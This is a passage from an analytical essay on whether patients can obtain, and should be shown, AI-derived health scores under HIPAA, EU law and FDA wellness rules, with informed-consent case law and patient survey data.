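Some software calculates a score each time a clinician opens the chart and saves nothing. That leaves no record to copy, and the hospital doesn't have to recalculate the score because it doesn't have to create new analyses. Cordovano wants clinicians to write such outputs into their notes, which would create a record patients could request, but the right of access doesn't require clinicians to do so. A hospital that didn't want to share scores could set its software not to keep them, but it would lose evidence it would need if a score later turned out to be wrong.

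It can also be hard to show that anyone used a score. A nurse may see a warning of possible sepsis and judge it a false alarm. Considering and rejecting the warning seems enough to count as using it in part, but a hospital could argue otherwise. A patient whose score was too low to trigger anything may also have a claim, because a hospital that contacts only the people above a cut-off has also made a decision about everyone below it.

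Access also depends on who holds the output. If a vendor calculates scores on a hospital's behalf, the vendor is a business associate, and the hospital must provide access to the vendor's records as well as its own. This doesn't apply to a company that deals directly with consumers. If a patient shows her doctor a readiness score of 3 from her watch, and the doctor writes it down and changes her medication, the note becomes part of her medical record, but the calculation behind the score stays with the watch maker.

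Hospitals can avoid most of these disputes by requiring in the purchase contract that the software save each output as the clinician saw it, with the date and the software version. Staff can then answer a request by sending a copy.

### Immediate release and its exceptions

Under HIPAA, a hospital can wait for the patient to ask for records and then take up to a month to respond. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 led to stricter rules against "information blocking" (practices likely to interfere with access to electronic health information). According to the Journal of AHIMA, hospitals had to share eight types of clinical notes from April 2021. The ban on blocking covered only a standard list of data until October 6, 2022, and has since covered all electronic health information in the designated record set. So if an AI output belongs in that set, the patient can ask for it, and withholding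 it could count as information blocking.

Under the rules, a hospital that holds back all finished results for a week so that doctors can phone first is interfering with access, although the rules don't require hospitals to post every result within minutes. Many hospitals decided that the safest course was immediate release, which means putting a result in the patient's online record as soon as it is ready, so a patient can read her biopsy report before her doctor does.

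An AI finding that a radiologist has included in a report is released with the report. It is less clear what should happen to an algorithm's flag on a scan that no radiologist has read yet. A hospital could treat the flag as unfinished work, as HHS treats a laboratory report whose results aren't final. But HHS wrote that rule for laboratories, so the hospital would be arguing by analogy. The argument would be weaker if a clinician had already acted on the flag.

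The information-blocking rules have several exceptions, including ones for privacy, security and requests that a hospital can't feasibly meet. The exception for preventing harm is the one that matters for bad news. To withhold a patient's own results under it, a clinician must reasonably believe that doing so will substantially reduce a risk to someone's life or physical safety, so distress alone isn't enough. A hospital therefore can't delay every high risk score on the ground that high scores frighten people, though a doctor could delay one for a patient she believes might harm himself after reading it. A hospital can also withhold results if the patient asks it to.

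State law can also justify a delay, because a delay the law requires isn't information blocking. Kentucky and Texas keep pathology and radiology reports that are likely to show cancer, and some genetic results, off the portal for about three days. California generally bars electronic release of certain results, including positive findings of cancer, until a clinician has talked to the patient. Legislatures amend their lists of covered results, so a hospital should check the current text. Because the lists name kinds of test, a cancer risk estimate that a model calculated from routine blood tests might reach the portal immediately, while the biopsy report that followed had to wait.

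### What European patients can demand

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a wider right of access than HIPAA does. Article 15 lets people obtain the personal data that an organization holds about them, and it applies to watch makers and app companies as well as hospitals. Personal data include conclusions that software has drawn about a person, and nobody has to show that the data influenced a decision. A wearer in Lyon can therefore ask a company for her stored readiness scores, which a wearer in Boston can't do under HIPAA, but she can't demand the formula used to calculate them.

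Patients have a harder time getting an explanation of an AI-derived metric than getting a copy of it. Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from significant decisions "based solely on automated processing" and entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved. Ankolekar points out in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that most clinical AI falls outside Article 22 because a clinician formally makes the decision. She calls this a paradox, since the human check meant to protect patients also weakens their claim to an explanation. This happens even if the clinician simply accepted the software's suggestion.

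The EU's AI Act could fill part of this gap. Its *Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making* lets a person ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. The person must also consider the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

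The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, so it excludes much of medicine. Ankolekar writes that the Act gives patients grounds to seek explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations, and notes that many clinical systems will count as high-risk because they are medical devices. But medical devices enter the high-risk category through Annex I. Annex III does include some health uses, such as triage of emergency patients and decisions about eligibility for public health services. A patient may therefore have a right to an explanation if software placed them low in an emergency queue, but may not if an algorithm read their scan.

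AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, warns that operators can argue that even a listed system falls under one of the Act's exceptions and so isn't high-risk, in which case nobody has to explain it.

The date on which Article 86 began to apply is also not entirely certain. The Austrian Social Ministry (2025) told consumers that it would apply from August 2, 2026. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It doesn't directly affect the right to explanation, which is in Chapter IX (European Commission, *Article 86*). The rest of the Act became generally applicable on August 2, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), and on a plain reading Article 86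 did too.

However, the rules for classifying a system as high-risk have been postponed, and for Annex III systems they apply only from December 2, 2027. Until then, an operator could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain. A patient could answer that the article refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. The patient's reading seems slightly better, but a hospital with a triage system would be wise to prepare explanations now rather than risk a dispute. The rules for AI in medical devices apply from August 2, 2028 (Reed Smith, 2026).

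### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation that builds on the GDPR's right of access, will give people online access to their electronic health records across the EU. According to the European Patients' Forum, it covers patient summaries, prescriptions, dispensed medicines, medical images and their reports, test results, and discharge summaries. Countries can add more. Risk scores aren't on the list, so a patient will probably see one only if it appears in a report or summary.

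The regulation also lets countries temporarily delay a patient's access to a record when a professional judges that a new finding, such as a severe diagnosis, could significantly affect the patient's health. The delay gives the professional time to explain the finding in person. Bad news is much easier to delay under this rule than under the American rules, which require a danger to someone's life or physical safety. Each country decides whether to allow delays, so patients with the same result could wait different lengths of time in different countries.

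Most of this does not apply yet. According to BDO's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)* (2025), the general provisions apply from March 26, 2027, and other obligations from March 2029 and March 2031, with images and test results covered from the last date. Patients in most EU countries already have some online access. HealthManagement (2026) reports that, in 2024, 23 member states said at least 80% of their population could use an online access service. Only nine had connected every category of health care provider, and the underlying study found that data still took too long to reach patients.

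### The FDA's line between wellness and medicine

The law can also restrict companies that want to show people health metrics, because some displays turn a product into a medical device. Under American law, software isn't a device if its purpose is to encourage a healthy lifestyle and it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. A dispute over Whoop's blood pressure feature in 2025 and 2026 tested the limits of this exclusion and then changed them.

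Whoop's wristband has a feature called Blood Pressure Insights, which reads the wearer's pulse during sleep. After the wearer enters three readings from an ordinary cuff, the feature estimates their systolic and diastolic pressure each morning. The app showed a range and its midpoint on a gauge colored green, yellow and orange. Whoop had no clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for the feature and said it didn't need any.

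The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025), sent on July 14, rejected that view. The agency reasoned that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high and low blood pressure, whatever the company says it is for. It also cited the colors, because they marked out a target range. The agency wrote that Whoop's disclaimers didn't change its conclusion and that it had evidence people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

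The agency also argued that a wrong estimate could do harm. A person with hypertension who sees falsely low numbers at home may believe she is well. If her doctor then gets a high reading, both may attribute it to nervousness in the clinic (white coat hypertension), and she may go untreated.

Whoop publicly disagreed, arguing that the feature helps people understand how their bodies respond to daily life. It compared the feature to tracking heart rate variability, which needs no clearance.

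Karow (2026), in *WHOOP, There It Is*, criticized both sides. She wrote that the agency's reasoning would make a bathroom scale a medical device, because weight is associated with diagnosing obesity. She also pointed out that Garmin colors its heart rate zones and nobody objects. But she thought Whoop had badly damaged its case by advertising "medical-grade health & performance insights". Her comparison with the scale is clever but limited. A scale measures weight directly, and its owner can check it on another scale, whereas an estimate inferred from a pulse at the wrist can be wrong without the wearer noticing.

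On January 6, 2026, the FDA changed its policy in *General Wellness* (2026), guidance that isn't legally binding but describes which products the agency doesn't plan to regulate. Under the guidance, a noninvasive wearable can show blood pressure, blood oxygen, blood glucose or heart rate variability as a wellness product if it isn't intended to diagnose or manage disease, replace a cleared device or prompt specific clinical action. Values that resemble clinical ones need validation, but the maker's own testing can be enough. One of the FDA's examples, a wristband that assesses activity and recovery and reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure, closely resembles Whoop's product.

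The guidance sets no limit on how wrong a validated estimate may be. The agency also states that being covered by the policy doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective. Its 2025 concern about falsely low readings therefore still applies, but the maker, rather than the regulator, is now largely responsible for checking.

Makers of wellness products may not explain clearly what a worrying number means. If a wearer's blood pressure estimates have stayed around 160/100 for a month, the app may show her the values, the trend and her own baseline, and relate them to sleep or stress. It may also say that an evaluation by a health care professional could be helpful. It may not name hypertension, call the reading abnormal, mark the clinical threshold on the chart or send ongoing alerts to help her manage a condition. A harm anchor, which marks the level at which clinicians begin to worry,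 would probably count as a clinical threshold.

Apple, by contrast, obtained FDA clearance for its hypertension notification in September 2025, so its watch can name the condition. Someone wearing both devices could get a number from the other device, with no diagnosis, while the Apple watch warned of possible hypertension without showing a number.

### What Whoop changed

The FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026), dated June 17, ended the case. The agency wrote that it didn't intend to enforce the device requirements against the feature "as modified", based on Whoop's changes to the product and its labeling and on the new guidance. The letter isn't a clearance, and it doesn't cover later changes or Whoop's other features. It also doesn't describe the changes Whoop made.

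A Whoop spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the company had adjusted the boundaries on the dial so that nobody would think it was classifying blood pressure clinically. The company told Fierce Biotech that the changes were "purely visual" and didn't affect the feature's benefits. Neither account gives the old or new boundaries or mentions the colors. According to Karow, Whoop had also stopped calling the feature "medical" or "clinical grade" by January, but she saw no other change to the interface at that point.

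Whoop appears to still show users their blood pressure numbers. In mid-2026, the *Blood Pressure Insights* page on its Australian site still described daily systolic and diastolic estimates, shown as a range, with weekly, monthly and six-month trends and the same three cuff readings for calibration. The page states that the feature can't diagnose or manage hypertension and tells users not to change medication because of it.

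Whoop kept the estimate and changed what the display implied about it. Companies can likewise check whether the words, markings and alerts on each screen turn the reading into a medical judgment. Borderline cases will be difficult. As Karow noted, the guidance doesn't say whether a wellness product may color its readings, and most people still take a green zone on a blood pressure dial to mean that they are fine.

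### Software for clinicians and software for patients

A different test applies to hospital software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that software isn't a device if it gives clinicians recommendations based on medical information and lets them review the basis for those recommendations. Software that analyzes scans, heart tracings or other signals doesn't qualify for this exemption. The FDA doesn't plan to enforce device rules on a program that estimates a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the same program stays under FDA oversight if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

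The exemption covers software intended for clinicians. Decision support for patients and caregivers generally counts as a medical device, according to the training organization CITI Program. A patient version of an exempt risk calculator is therefore a different product, and its vendor may need clearance for it. A hospital that releases a stored score because a patient asked for her record is instead meeting its duty under HIPAA.

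The law is least settled for chatbots. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the wellness guidance doesn't specifically address AI products and questions remain about generative AI. OpenAI's disclaimers about diagnosis and treatment may not settle the matter, since the FDA didn't treat Whoop's as decisive in 2025.

HIPAA mostly stops applying once a patient moves her records to a consumer chatbot. She can direct a hospital to send her records to a company of her choice, and the hospital isn't responsible for what happens to them after they arrive. Any summary the chatbot then writes is between her and that company, but a summary that the hospital's own software wrote and a clinician relied on would be part of her record. In the EU, the AI Act's disclosure duty covers chatbots whether or not they count as high-risk (Goodwin, *Not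 Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026).

The table below shows how these rules apply to four common outputs.

| Output | Can an American patient demand it? | Can a European patient demand it? | Limits on showing it in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital risk score | Probably, if the hospital stored it and someone used it in her care | Yes, if stored; a right to an explanation only for certain uses, such as emergency triage | The FDA exempts some software for clinicians, but a version for patients may need clearance |
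| Stored scan result | Yes, including the images; some states delay results that may show cancer | Yes, under the GDPR; online access under the Health Data Space from 2031, with possible national delays | Software that analyzes the scan is a medical device |
| Watch readiness score | Not from the maker under HIPAA; a doctor's note of the score is part of her record | Yes, from the maker, but not the formula | A wellness product can't name diseases, show clinical thresholds or recommend treatment |
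| Chatbot summary | Not from a consumer chatbot under HIPAA; probably yes if the hospital stored it and a clinician used it | Yes, if the company stored it | The FDA hasn't clearly settled how the wellness policy applies |

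## Who should decide: patient, clinician, hospital or maker

Access laws mostly help patients who ask. A patient who doesn't know a score exists won't ask for it, so somebody else decides whether she hears about it. Courts have considered a closely related question for decades, how much a doctor must tell a patient before treatment, and they disagree about whose judgment should count.

### Three standards for what a doctor must say

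The oldest standard is professional custom. In Natanson v. Kline (1960), as Cohen recounts, the Kansas Supreme Court required only the disclosures that a reasonable doctor would make in similar circumstances. Other courts ask what a reasonable patient would want to know. One could also ask what the particular patient would want to know, however unusual her reasons.

The best-known statement of the reasonable-patient standard is *Canterbury v Spence*, decided in 1972 by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. A young man had back surgery without being told that it might paralyze him. The judges doubted that doctors had any real custom about what to disclose. They suspected that expert witnesses would present their own opinions as custom, or that a habit of saying nothing would become the rule. They also separated two tasks that the professional standard combines. Identifying a risk takes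 medical training, but judging whether it would matter to the patient usually doesn't, so medical custom can't settle that question.

The same judges rejected a purely subjective standard. Doctors would have to guess what each patient cared about, and a patient who has suffered the harm can't reliably say what he would have chosen beforehand.

The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) made the particular patient's concerns part of the test for which risks a doctor must disclose. Mrs. Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell her. She routinely left this risk out because she thought most women who knew about it would ask for a caesarean, against their own interests. The baby was injured. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the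 patient's position would probably find it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this patient would. A doctor therefore doesn't have to guess at hidden concerns, but she can't ignore the ones she has heard about. The court added that percentages alone can't determine whether a risk is material, and that a doctor doesn't fulfil her duty by overwhelming a patient with technical detail.

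American states split roughly evenly between the professional standard and a patient-based one, according to Cohen, and some require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures.

These cases concern the risks of a treatment that a doctor proposes, whereas an AI-derived metric usually estimates what a patient has or may develop. But the Canterbury judges also listed the likely result of leaving a condition untreated among the things a doctor should discuss, and a risk estimate often predicts that result. A patient deciding whether to take a statin needs to know how likely a heart attack is without one, and it makes little difference to her whether a model or a paper chart produced the number. When nobody is proposing a treatment, the consent cases don't directly apply. A duty to tell the patient would then have to come from the doctor's general duty of care or from ethics,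 though materiality is still a sensible test to borrow.

### Therapeutic privilege

Therapeutic privilege is a doctor's claimed power to withhold information because it would harm the patient. The Canterbury judges accepted it when disclosure would make patients too ill or distraught to decide rationally, or might cause them psychological damage. They also recognized that it could defeat the duty to disclose, so they limited it. A doctor can't use it to stop a patient from refusing treatment the doctor thinks is needed. The doctor must also produce the evidence that the privilege applies, and may have to tell a close relative instead.

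The UK Supreme Court allows doctors to withhold a risk if they reasonably believe that disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health, but it held that this exception, known as therapeutic privilege, did not apply to Mrs. Montgomery's obstetrician. Canadian courts disagree about whether the privilege exists. *A Critique of Canadian Jurisprudence on the Therapeutic Privilege Exception* (2018) proposes allowing it only as a last resort, when substantial and prolonged harm is significantly likely.

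Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a raised risk of lung cancer. If her doctor doesn't tell her because she would insist on a scan the doctor considers pointless, the doctor repeats the obstetrician's mistake. The doctor may argue strongly against the scan, but she has to tell the patient about the risk. A doctor whose patient is in a suicidal crisis has a much better case for delaying a result until the crisis has passed.

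The privilege also depends on a judgment about one patient, so it isn't available to a hospital that hides every high score because high scores upset people, or to a company that has never met its users. Withholding a score under the privilege doesn't remove it from the record, and the patient may still be able to obtain it under the access rules.

### Four arguments for disclosing AI, applied to its output

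Hatherley's case against a duty to disclose AI applies only to software that supports a clinician's decision and doesn't change after release. The case is strong within those limits, but much of it is weaker when the question is whether to show patients what the software found.

The argument from risk is that if patients have a right to choose whether to run serious risks, they should know how medical software can fail. Attackers can feed it doctored data, a system that works in one hospital may fail in another, and many systems serve white patients better than others. Hatherley answers that attackers mostly want to commit insurance fraud and that simple detectors catch most doctored data. He argues that a system that is dangerous in a new hospital shouldn't be running there, even if patients agree to it. He adds that nobody expects clinicians to warn patients about their own biases, which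 may do as much harm.

His point about dangerous systems fully applies to outputs, since showing a patient an unreliable score doesn't make it reliable. The comparison with clinicians' biases works less well, because a hospital can print a model's error rate next to the score but nobody can attach one to a doctor's prejudice. Showing the score can also expose a mistake. Fessenko's *Privacy Implications of AI-Enabled Predictive Analytics in Clinical Diagnostics* describes a program that estimated the chance of dying from pneumonia so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. It rated people with asthma as low risk because hospitals had usually admitted them at once and the data showed few bad outcomes. An asthmatic patient who saw that rating would have had good reason to object.

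Ploug and Holm argue that patients have a right to refuse diagnosis that involves AI. They base this on a right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as the worry that a few companies will monopolize diagnosis. Hatherley thinks such a right would cover far too much, because patients also had rational concerns about managed care, in which insurers control treatment, and those concerns gave them no right to refuse it. Hospitals would also have to keep a second set of equipment for patients who refused. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* similarly finds no unrestricted right to choose which thinking aids a clinician uses, but gives more weight to specific objections, such as objections to sending records to an outside vendor or using a model that nobody has validated in the patient's population.

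A patient who wants to see her score is asking for information about herself. The hospital can keep using the software and doesn't have to buy a second scanner for her. Cost is still an objection, though a smaller one, because each score a hospital shows may need someone to explain it.

According to the materiality argument, clinicians must disclose AI because many patients would decide differently if they knew about it. Surveys give this some support. Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, cite one in which 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with a physician relying on AI, and another in which 63% said it was very true that they would want to be notified. Hatherley replies that preferences can't settle what doctors owe. He argues that in a homophobic society, many patients might change their decisions on learning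 that their doctor was gay, but the doctor would have no duty to tell them. He also borrows Cohen's comparison of AI with other influences on a doctor's advice, including "vague memories from a medical school lecture," and regards aversion to algorithms as an irrational bias that a reasonable patient wouldn't have.

None of this is a strong reason to withhold a finding. A 30% chance of a disease affects what a patient should do, whether or not she likes algorithms, and it would matter just as much if a doctor had calculated it by hand. The comparison with memories does hold for a weak output that the doctor briefly considered and set aside. Showing that to the patient like a laboratory result would give it more weight than it had in her care.

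The law is still mostly consistent with Hatherley's position on the narrower question of disclosing AI use. Cohen concluded in 2020 that American doctors generally wouldn't be liable for not disclosing it. He thought there might be exceptions if the patient asks, the system is opaque, it plays an outsized part in the decision, or the hospital uses it to save money. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Medical Economics in *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that current doctrine doesn't necessarily impose a duty to disclose in most cases, though few courts have considered the question.

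The argument from autonomy is that software reflects values the patient may not share. IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked treatments likely to lengthen life above those likely to improve its quality. A threshold set to avoid false alarms will suit some patients and not others. Hatherley answers that the software only assists, so a clinician who knows which values are built in can still discuss the options with the patient. He also notes that textbooks contain values too, and that telling a patient about an opaque system doesn't make it less opaque.

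His answer depends on having a clinician between the patient and the metric, as there usually is in a hospital. A watch or phone shows the category directly to the patient. That category reflects its maker's values, and nobody is there to explain that a different threshold would have produced a different one. Even in a hospital, a patient who sees only "high risk" is getting someone's choice of threshold along with the estimate, so she should be told what the threshold is and who set it.

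### Telling, asking and the limits of consent

Mello, Char and Xu leave more room for disclosure than Hatherley does. They propose that hospitals ask two questions about each tool, which Mello sets out in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*. First, how great is the risk of physical harm, given how likely an error is to reach the patient and how bad it would be? Second, does the patient have a meaningful chance to act, either by opting out or by changing her behavior in ways that serve her interests? The hospital uses the answers to decide whether to ask the patient, tell her, or do neither.

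The second question fits outputs well, since a risk estimate is often worth showing because the patient can act on it. But the proposal is about tools. Mello's list of six things to disclose includes what the tool does, the clinician's role and how the organization monitors performance, but not the patient's own result. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), the proposal also leaves out AI that works without human oversight, which the researchers called rare. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI agent renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, with physicians checking its work only at first.

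A newer framework starts from patients. Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, surveyed 21 members of patient and family advisory councils at nine sites of a large American health network, and interviewed 20 of them. On a five-point scale, the members agreed that patients should be informed about AI in their care (4.48), were close to neutral on whether patients should be able to opt out (3.33), and firmly opposed letting AI make treatment decisions alone (1.38). The researchers then proposed three tiers:

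| Tier | What happens | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The hospital gives written notice; the patient does nothing | Low-risk, reliable tools |
| Assent | Staff tell the patient, and she agrees or declines | Intermediate risk, such as software that records a visit and drafts the notes |
| Informed consent | Staff discuss risks, benefits and alternatives | High risk, or intermediate risk where declining would itself increase the danger |

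Under the framework, a tool that would otherwise need only a notice can require patients' assent if they have limited access to its output and can't easily correct it. A hospital that hides scores may therefore need more agreement from its patients.

Stein and colleagues also respond to the comparison between AI and other aids to a doctor's thinking, arguing that AI tools are harder to explain, have less consistent proof of benefit, and usually appear as unrequested prompts to act. This is a better reply to Hatherley than their appeal to what patients say they want, which is open to his counterexample of the gay doctor. The framework's weak point is that each health system grades the risk of its own tools. The evidence is also limited, since 20 of the 21 participants were white and 17 had at least a bachelor's degree.

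Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, think the calls for consent expect too much of it. An operation without consent is an assault, but consent can't fix a bad test. They compare a mental health chatbot that screens for depression, which a patient can decline, with a sepsis alert built into the hospital's records system, which neither patient nor doctor can usually opt out of. The hospital owes all patients an alert that is accurate, safe and fair, and mentioning it in the admission papers doesn't remove that obligation. Hatherley similarly fears that hospitals and developers will use disclosure to protect themselves when their software causes harm.

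Spector-Bagdady and London's distinction can separate two decisions about a single tool. Running a model across everyone's records is a feature of the hospital, so the hospital must answer for it. Seeing one's own result is a private choice that affects other people very little, and Spector-Bagdady and London hold that a patient's autonomy counts most in such choices.

Consumer tools have no doctor to explain their limits. *Direct-to-Consumer AI Health Services* (Chia, Beck and colleagues, 2026) proposes "precision consent", in which the software gives each user the warnings that apply to her. Its example is DermAssist, an app Google offered from 2021 to 2024 that identified skin conditions from photographs. The training data included 46 patients with the darkest skin type, about 0.3% of the total, and the test data included one such patient. The app got that case right, so its measured accuracy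 for the group was 100%. Few consumers would find these figures in a scientific supplement or know how to interpret them.

Chia and colleagues suggest that such an app should warn a user when her photograph is unlike those it was trained on, and decline to answer when it is too uncertain. They also want users to set the balance between missed disease and false alarms. If a missed cancer is *M* times as bad as a false alarm, the software should raise the alarm when the probability of cancer is above 1 ÷ (1 + *M*). The common default of 50% therefore treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Someone who thinks a missed cancer is 19 times as bad should want an alarm above 5%.

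Letting the software decline to answer is the easiest of these options to adopt because users don't have to do anything. But it would most often turn away people missing from the training data, who may also have the fewest alternatives. A personal threshold is harder to adopt because it works only if the software's probabilities are accurate, and the maker would have to test the software at every setting users could choose.

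### What each party knows

The **maker** knows things that hospitals, clinicians and patients can't see, above all what the software actually predicts. Fessenko describes a program that hospitals used to find patients for extra care, which forecast their needs from past medical spending. Because Black patients had less access to care, they had cost less, and the program rated them healthier than they were. Whoever chose spending as the stand-in for illness decided who would get help, and no doctor could have detected that choice from the score.

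A maker has to set some default, so it is at fault mainly when it doesn't say what it chose. Commercial pressure also affects the choice, since a product that alarms too many people loses customers and one that never finds anything looks useless. Makers should be the ones to report how a model performs in each group and to decide when it should give no answer. Where a hospital or a user could reasonably weigh false alarms and missed findings differently, the maker should publish the threshold and, if testing allows, let them change it.

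A **hospital** can compare a model's predictions with what later happened to its own patients, and it knows how many follow-up appointments it can offer. It also has financial and legal interests, so it may favor a tool for reasons unrelated to the patient. Mello advises hospitals to ask developers how closely the training population resembled their own patients, to write a notification policy for each tool, and to record its inputs, outputs and versions. The hospital should decide whether to run the model, where to set the alert threshold and what the portal shows by default. Patients should have seats on the committee that makes these decisions. The council members in Stein and colleagues' study gave opinions but had no influence over any model.

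The **clinician** knows the patient and can tell when a score rests on a mistake in the record or on an illness that has since passed. The Canterbury judges accepted that she makes the initial judgment about what to disclose. But she is short of time, and she may trust software too readily or dismiss it because it is software, both well-documented biases. In the focus groups for *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, patient advocates and ethicists tended to favor telling patients about AI, while physicians worried about overwhelming them and about the extra work. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, physicians were also responsible for the results of a system they couldn't audit or change. It makes sense for the clinician to decide whether a score is plausible for this person, whether it is material,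 and when and how to raise it. She is badly placed to judge whether the model works on average, and she shouldn't set the patient's priorities.

Only the **patient** knows which mistake she would regret more and what she would do with the information. But she can't check the model, and she may take its output for a diagnosis. Chia and colleagues cite a pilot study of a skin app in which 54% of patients with a harmless spot and a low-risk rating would have canceled their doctor's appointment.

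Patients also differ too much for one rule to suit them all. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, some patients saw no need to consent to AI analyzing their data, some wanted to consent once, and some wanted to be asked every time. Of the 51 Belgian men surveyed for the prostate study, 45% were willing to have AI used in their diagnosis, 45% were unsure and 10% were unwilling. Patients should decide whether to see a result, how far to look into it, what to do about it and whom to tell. The hospital still has to choose a default for those who express no preference, because many people never change a setting.

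### An estimate nobody asked for

Suppose a hospital wants to run a model over the records of 20,000 adults, none of whom has asked for this, to estimate each person's chance of developing chronic kidney disease within five years.

The hospital decides whether to use the model before involving any patients. It runs the model on old records, compares the estimates with what happened, and checks the results for each large group of patients. It also asks the maker exactly what the model counts as kidney disease. If the model fails these checks, the hospital ends the project rather than asking patients to accept the risk of a bad model.

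The next decision is the alert threshold. The maker ships the model with a threshold of 20%, which implies that a missed case is four times as bad as an unnecessary test. The hospital's committee of kidney specialists, family doctors and patients thinks nine times is more accurate, because the follow-up is only a blood and urine test. That lowers the threshold to 10% and raises the number of people flagged from 400 to 1,500. The laboratory confirms that it can handle the extra tests.

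The hospital then tells all 20,000 people what it is doing and asks whether they want to hear about predictions they didn't request. Fessenko argues that patients should be able to refuse such analysis altogether and still get care. That is easy to arrange here, because the hospital can leave a person's record out of the analysis. It couldn't sensibly do that with a sepsis alert.

The model gives Maria, who is 52, a 14% risk of kidney disease. Her family doctor receives the flag and notices that one of the blood tests behind it dates from a week when Maria was severely dehydrated. The estimate may be too high, but it is still plausible. Kidney disease is easy to test for and treatment can slow it, so a reasonable person would want to know. The doctor should settle this within days, because the flag may appear in the patient portal or Maria may ask for her record.

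From here the decisions are mostly Maria's. Her doctor tells her that the hospital's software has found something about her future health and asks whether she wants to discuss it. If she says yes, the doctor explains the estimate and the doubt about the blood test, and offers a repeat. Maria decides whether to have the repeat, and she can ask for a note in her record that the old result was misleading. If she makes clear that she doesn't want to know, the UK Supreme Court's reasoning about treatment risks suggests that her doctor may respect that. The doctor can't skip the conversation just because Maria is likely to demand a specialist. If the doctor believes the news would seriously harm Maria, the doctor should write down why and set a date to reconsider.

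Daniel's estimate is 6%, so it triggers no alert. Under the professional standard, his doctor would probably say nothing, since doctors don't usually mention scores below the alert threshold. A reasonable patient might not care about 6% either. But Daniel's father spent his last years on dialysis, and Daniel has told his doctor that he wants to hear about any risk to his kidneys. Under the second half of the Montgomery test, she should tell him. She can do so only if the hospital chose software that lets her see scores below the threshold.

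## Asking patients what they want to know, and when

Daniel's doctor could follow his wishes because he had told her what they were. Most patients have never had that conversation, so hospitals guess their wishes from surveys of patients in general. Those surveys are good evidence about when people want ordinary test results, but much weaker evidence about whether people want a prediction they never requested.

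### When patients want their results

Steitz, Turer and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results*, surveyed people who had read results on the portals of four American academic medical centers in the year after the ban on information blocking took effect. Of the people they emailed, 8,139 (18.8%) replied. Among those who answered the question on timing, 95.7% wanted their results as soon as they were available, even if no clinician had looked at them yet, as did 95.3% of those whose own results hadn't been normal.

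Of people who saw a result before a clinician contacted them, 46% felt less worried afterwards and 7.5% felt more worried. Worry rose more often after abnormal results (16.5%) than after normal ones (5.0%).

The 96% figure probably overstates the demand. Everyone in the survey already used a portal, so patients who avoid portals because they dread what they'll find couldn't take part. About two-thirds of respondents had at least a four-year college degree, and three of the four centers recruited from lists of patients who had agreed to take part in research.

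Suresh, Steitz and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Anxiety About Immediately Released Laboratory Test Results*, relied less on patients' memory. They surveyed patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in late 2025 and confirmed from hospital records that 13,898 of them had recently opened a result. While waiting, 28% had been at least somewhat worried, and 4.6% felt more worried after looking. For their next result, 88.3% planned to look immediately, 5.6% planned to wait for a clinician and the rest weren't sure. Even among those whose worry had risen, 79.5% would look immediately again.

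Abnormal results in general made no clear difference to anxiety at Vanderbilt. Two-thirds of the patients had at least one on record, and many were probably deviations too small to worry anyone. Tests that could diagnose cancer raised the odds of increased anxiety by about 55%. Being anxious beforehand also made a difference, although patients rated their earlier worry after seeing the result, which may have affected how they remembered it.

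Waiting for results also has drawbacks. *Don't Worry, We'll Call You* (Ross, Salmi and Lin, 2026) cites an analysis of nearly a million results in which patients repeatedly refreshed the portal while waiting for 26% of all results and 39% of those from sensitive tests. Salmi, who has a slow-growing brain tumor, would like to hear about her scans from her oncologist in person, but not if that means waiting 24 hours or longer. Many people would probably answer as she does, so "now, or from your doctor?" is a poor question unless it includes how many days the doctor will take.

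### Looking first isn't the same as choosing to

Two teams used the same 2024 national survey of American adults to estimate how many people see test results before a clinician discusses them. Richwine, Steitz and Everson (2026) found 58% in *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals*. Bather and colleagues found 68.6%, according to Rutgers Bloustein School's *Lindenfeld et al. Find Most Patients View Test Results Before the Doctor* (2026).

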